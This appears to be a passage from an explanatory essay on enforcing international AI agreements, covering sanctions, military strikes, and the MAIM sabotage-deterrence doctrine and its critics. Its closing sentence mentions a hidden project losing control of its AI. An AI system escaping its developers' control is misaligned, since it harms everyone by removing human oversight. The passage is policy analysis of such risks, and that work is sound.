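Detection reduces the danger only if somebody acts on it, and the nuclear record is discouraging. Early inspections found that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it had declared. Years of diplomacy followed, and North Korea built a bomb anyway. Twenty-six years after the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly testing one. The United States later responded by withdrawing from the treaty, which ended the limit.

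Under the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, members would first respond to an offender with ordinary pressure, such as economic sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, members would disrupt the offender's AI development. The draft requires each country to prohibit and prevent restricted research, which Scher thinks could mean prison sentences, but it doesn't set penalties for individuals itself.

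Sanctions work much better against some violators than others. A company that sells to the public has a lot to lose, and an embargo would quickly hurt a small country that needs imported chips. A great power halfway through a one-year project might accept the sanctions and finish. Sanctions could still deter violations if they were certain and severe enough, but China and the United States would each have to believe that the other's trading partners would join in.

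Governments have also used force. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and some historians think this led Iraq to put far more money and people into the secret enrichment programme that inspectors found ten years later. Israel also destroyed a building in Syria. Several years afterwards, the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been an undeclared reactor. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that countries in an AI moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

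Carlsmith accepts that a threat of this kind may be needed to enforce any agreement, since a country could always expel the inspectors and start again. Countries might even build their approved data centres in places that are easy to attack, so that each could trust the others to comply. Relying on such threats risks a war between great powers.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people would rely on such threats from the start. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that if a great power saw a rival building an AI that could dominate it, it would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The responses would escalate from espionage through covert sabotage and cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They argue that if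 every country expects this, none will make an all-out attempt at superintelligence.

MAIM has one clear advantage over a treaty, which is that no one has to sign it. It might also make a treaty more likely. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that rivals won't accept a voluntary halt unless someone can detect and stop violations. They think the threat of sabotage gives countries a reason to accept inspections, which can then lead to agreements.

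It is hard to decide when to attack. Hendrycks suggests a red line at fully automated AI research, with thousands of AI systems designing their successors. David Abecassis replies in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that this is about as late as anyone could act. Automation increases gradually, so a country could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Inspections would help rivals see how close it was, but under MAIM countries get inspections by threatening to attack, and the threat isn't credible until they can see how close the country is. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, which outsiders can watch.

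Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts give months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also think a somewhat vague line can deter. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke nuclear retaliation, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. But unlike a country that shuts down a power grid, an AI company may not know it has crossed the line, because it may not know how much of its own research is automated.

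Mistakes would be more serious under MAIM than under a treaty. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), imagines American spies noticing that China is stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and mistaking this for a rush to build superintelligence. That false alarm could start a war under MAIM, whereas under a treaty it might only lead to an unnecessary inspection. Spies can also miss real advances. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less equipment than its American rivals, partly because of better algorithms. Each side would know that the other might be about to strike on bad information, which gives both a reason to strike first.

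Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM, and that frightened countries would consider sabotage even without a doctrine for it. They are probably right, and clearer warnings might prevent some mistakes. But it is less obvious that countries would be safer planning on sabotage than trying to make it unnecessary.

Sabotage may also achieve too little. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work but never stopped it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also concludes that deterrence would delay AI progress but not halt it permanently. Researchers at the RAND Corporation add that a country has little reason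 to back down if it would lose its AI programme whether it stopped or was attacked. Rivals might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI to deter a determined government.

Sabotage causes a much longer delay if the victim can't replace what it loses. The computation developers use for training has been growing about fivefold a year, so an attack that destroyed 11% of a company's chips would set it back by only about four weeks. Under a treaty that controlled the supply of chips, a hidden project might never be able to replace them. Sabotage would therefore work better to enforce a treaty than to replace one. Even then, saboteurs would have to find the site first. MAIM is best suited to huge, visible data centres, which are also the easiest to inspect, and it does little about a small laboratory working on algorithms.

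Carlsmith worries that MAIM would collapse once countries learned to defend their projects against sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* describes how that could happen. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other covert methods, missiles would be the only threat left.

Two proposals from RAND would instead make countries less afraid of coming second. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on developments that made the Cold War nuclear standoff more stable, and propose deterring conflict over AI by making the United States more resilient. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A country that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough could take the time to investigate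 a suspicious building before bombing it, and would have less reason to start a secret project of its own. But neither approach would help much if a hidden project lost control of its AI, since the danger would then come from the AI itself rather than the country that built it.
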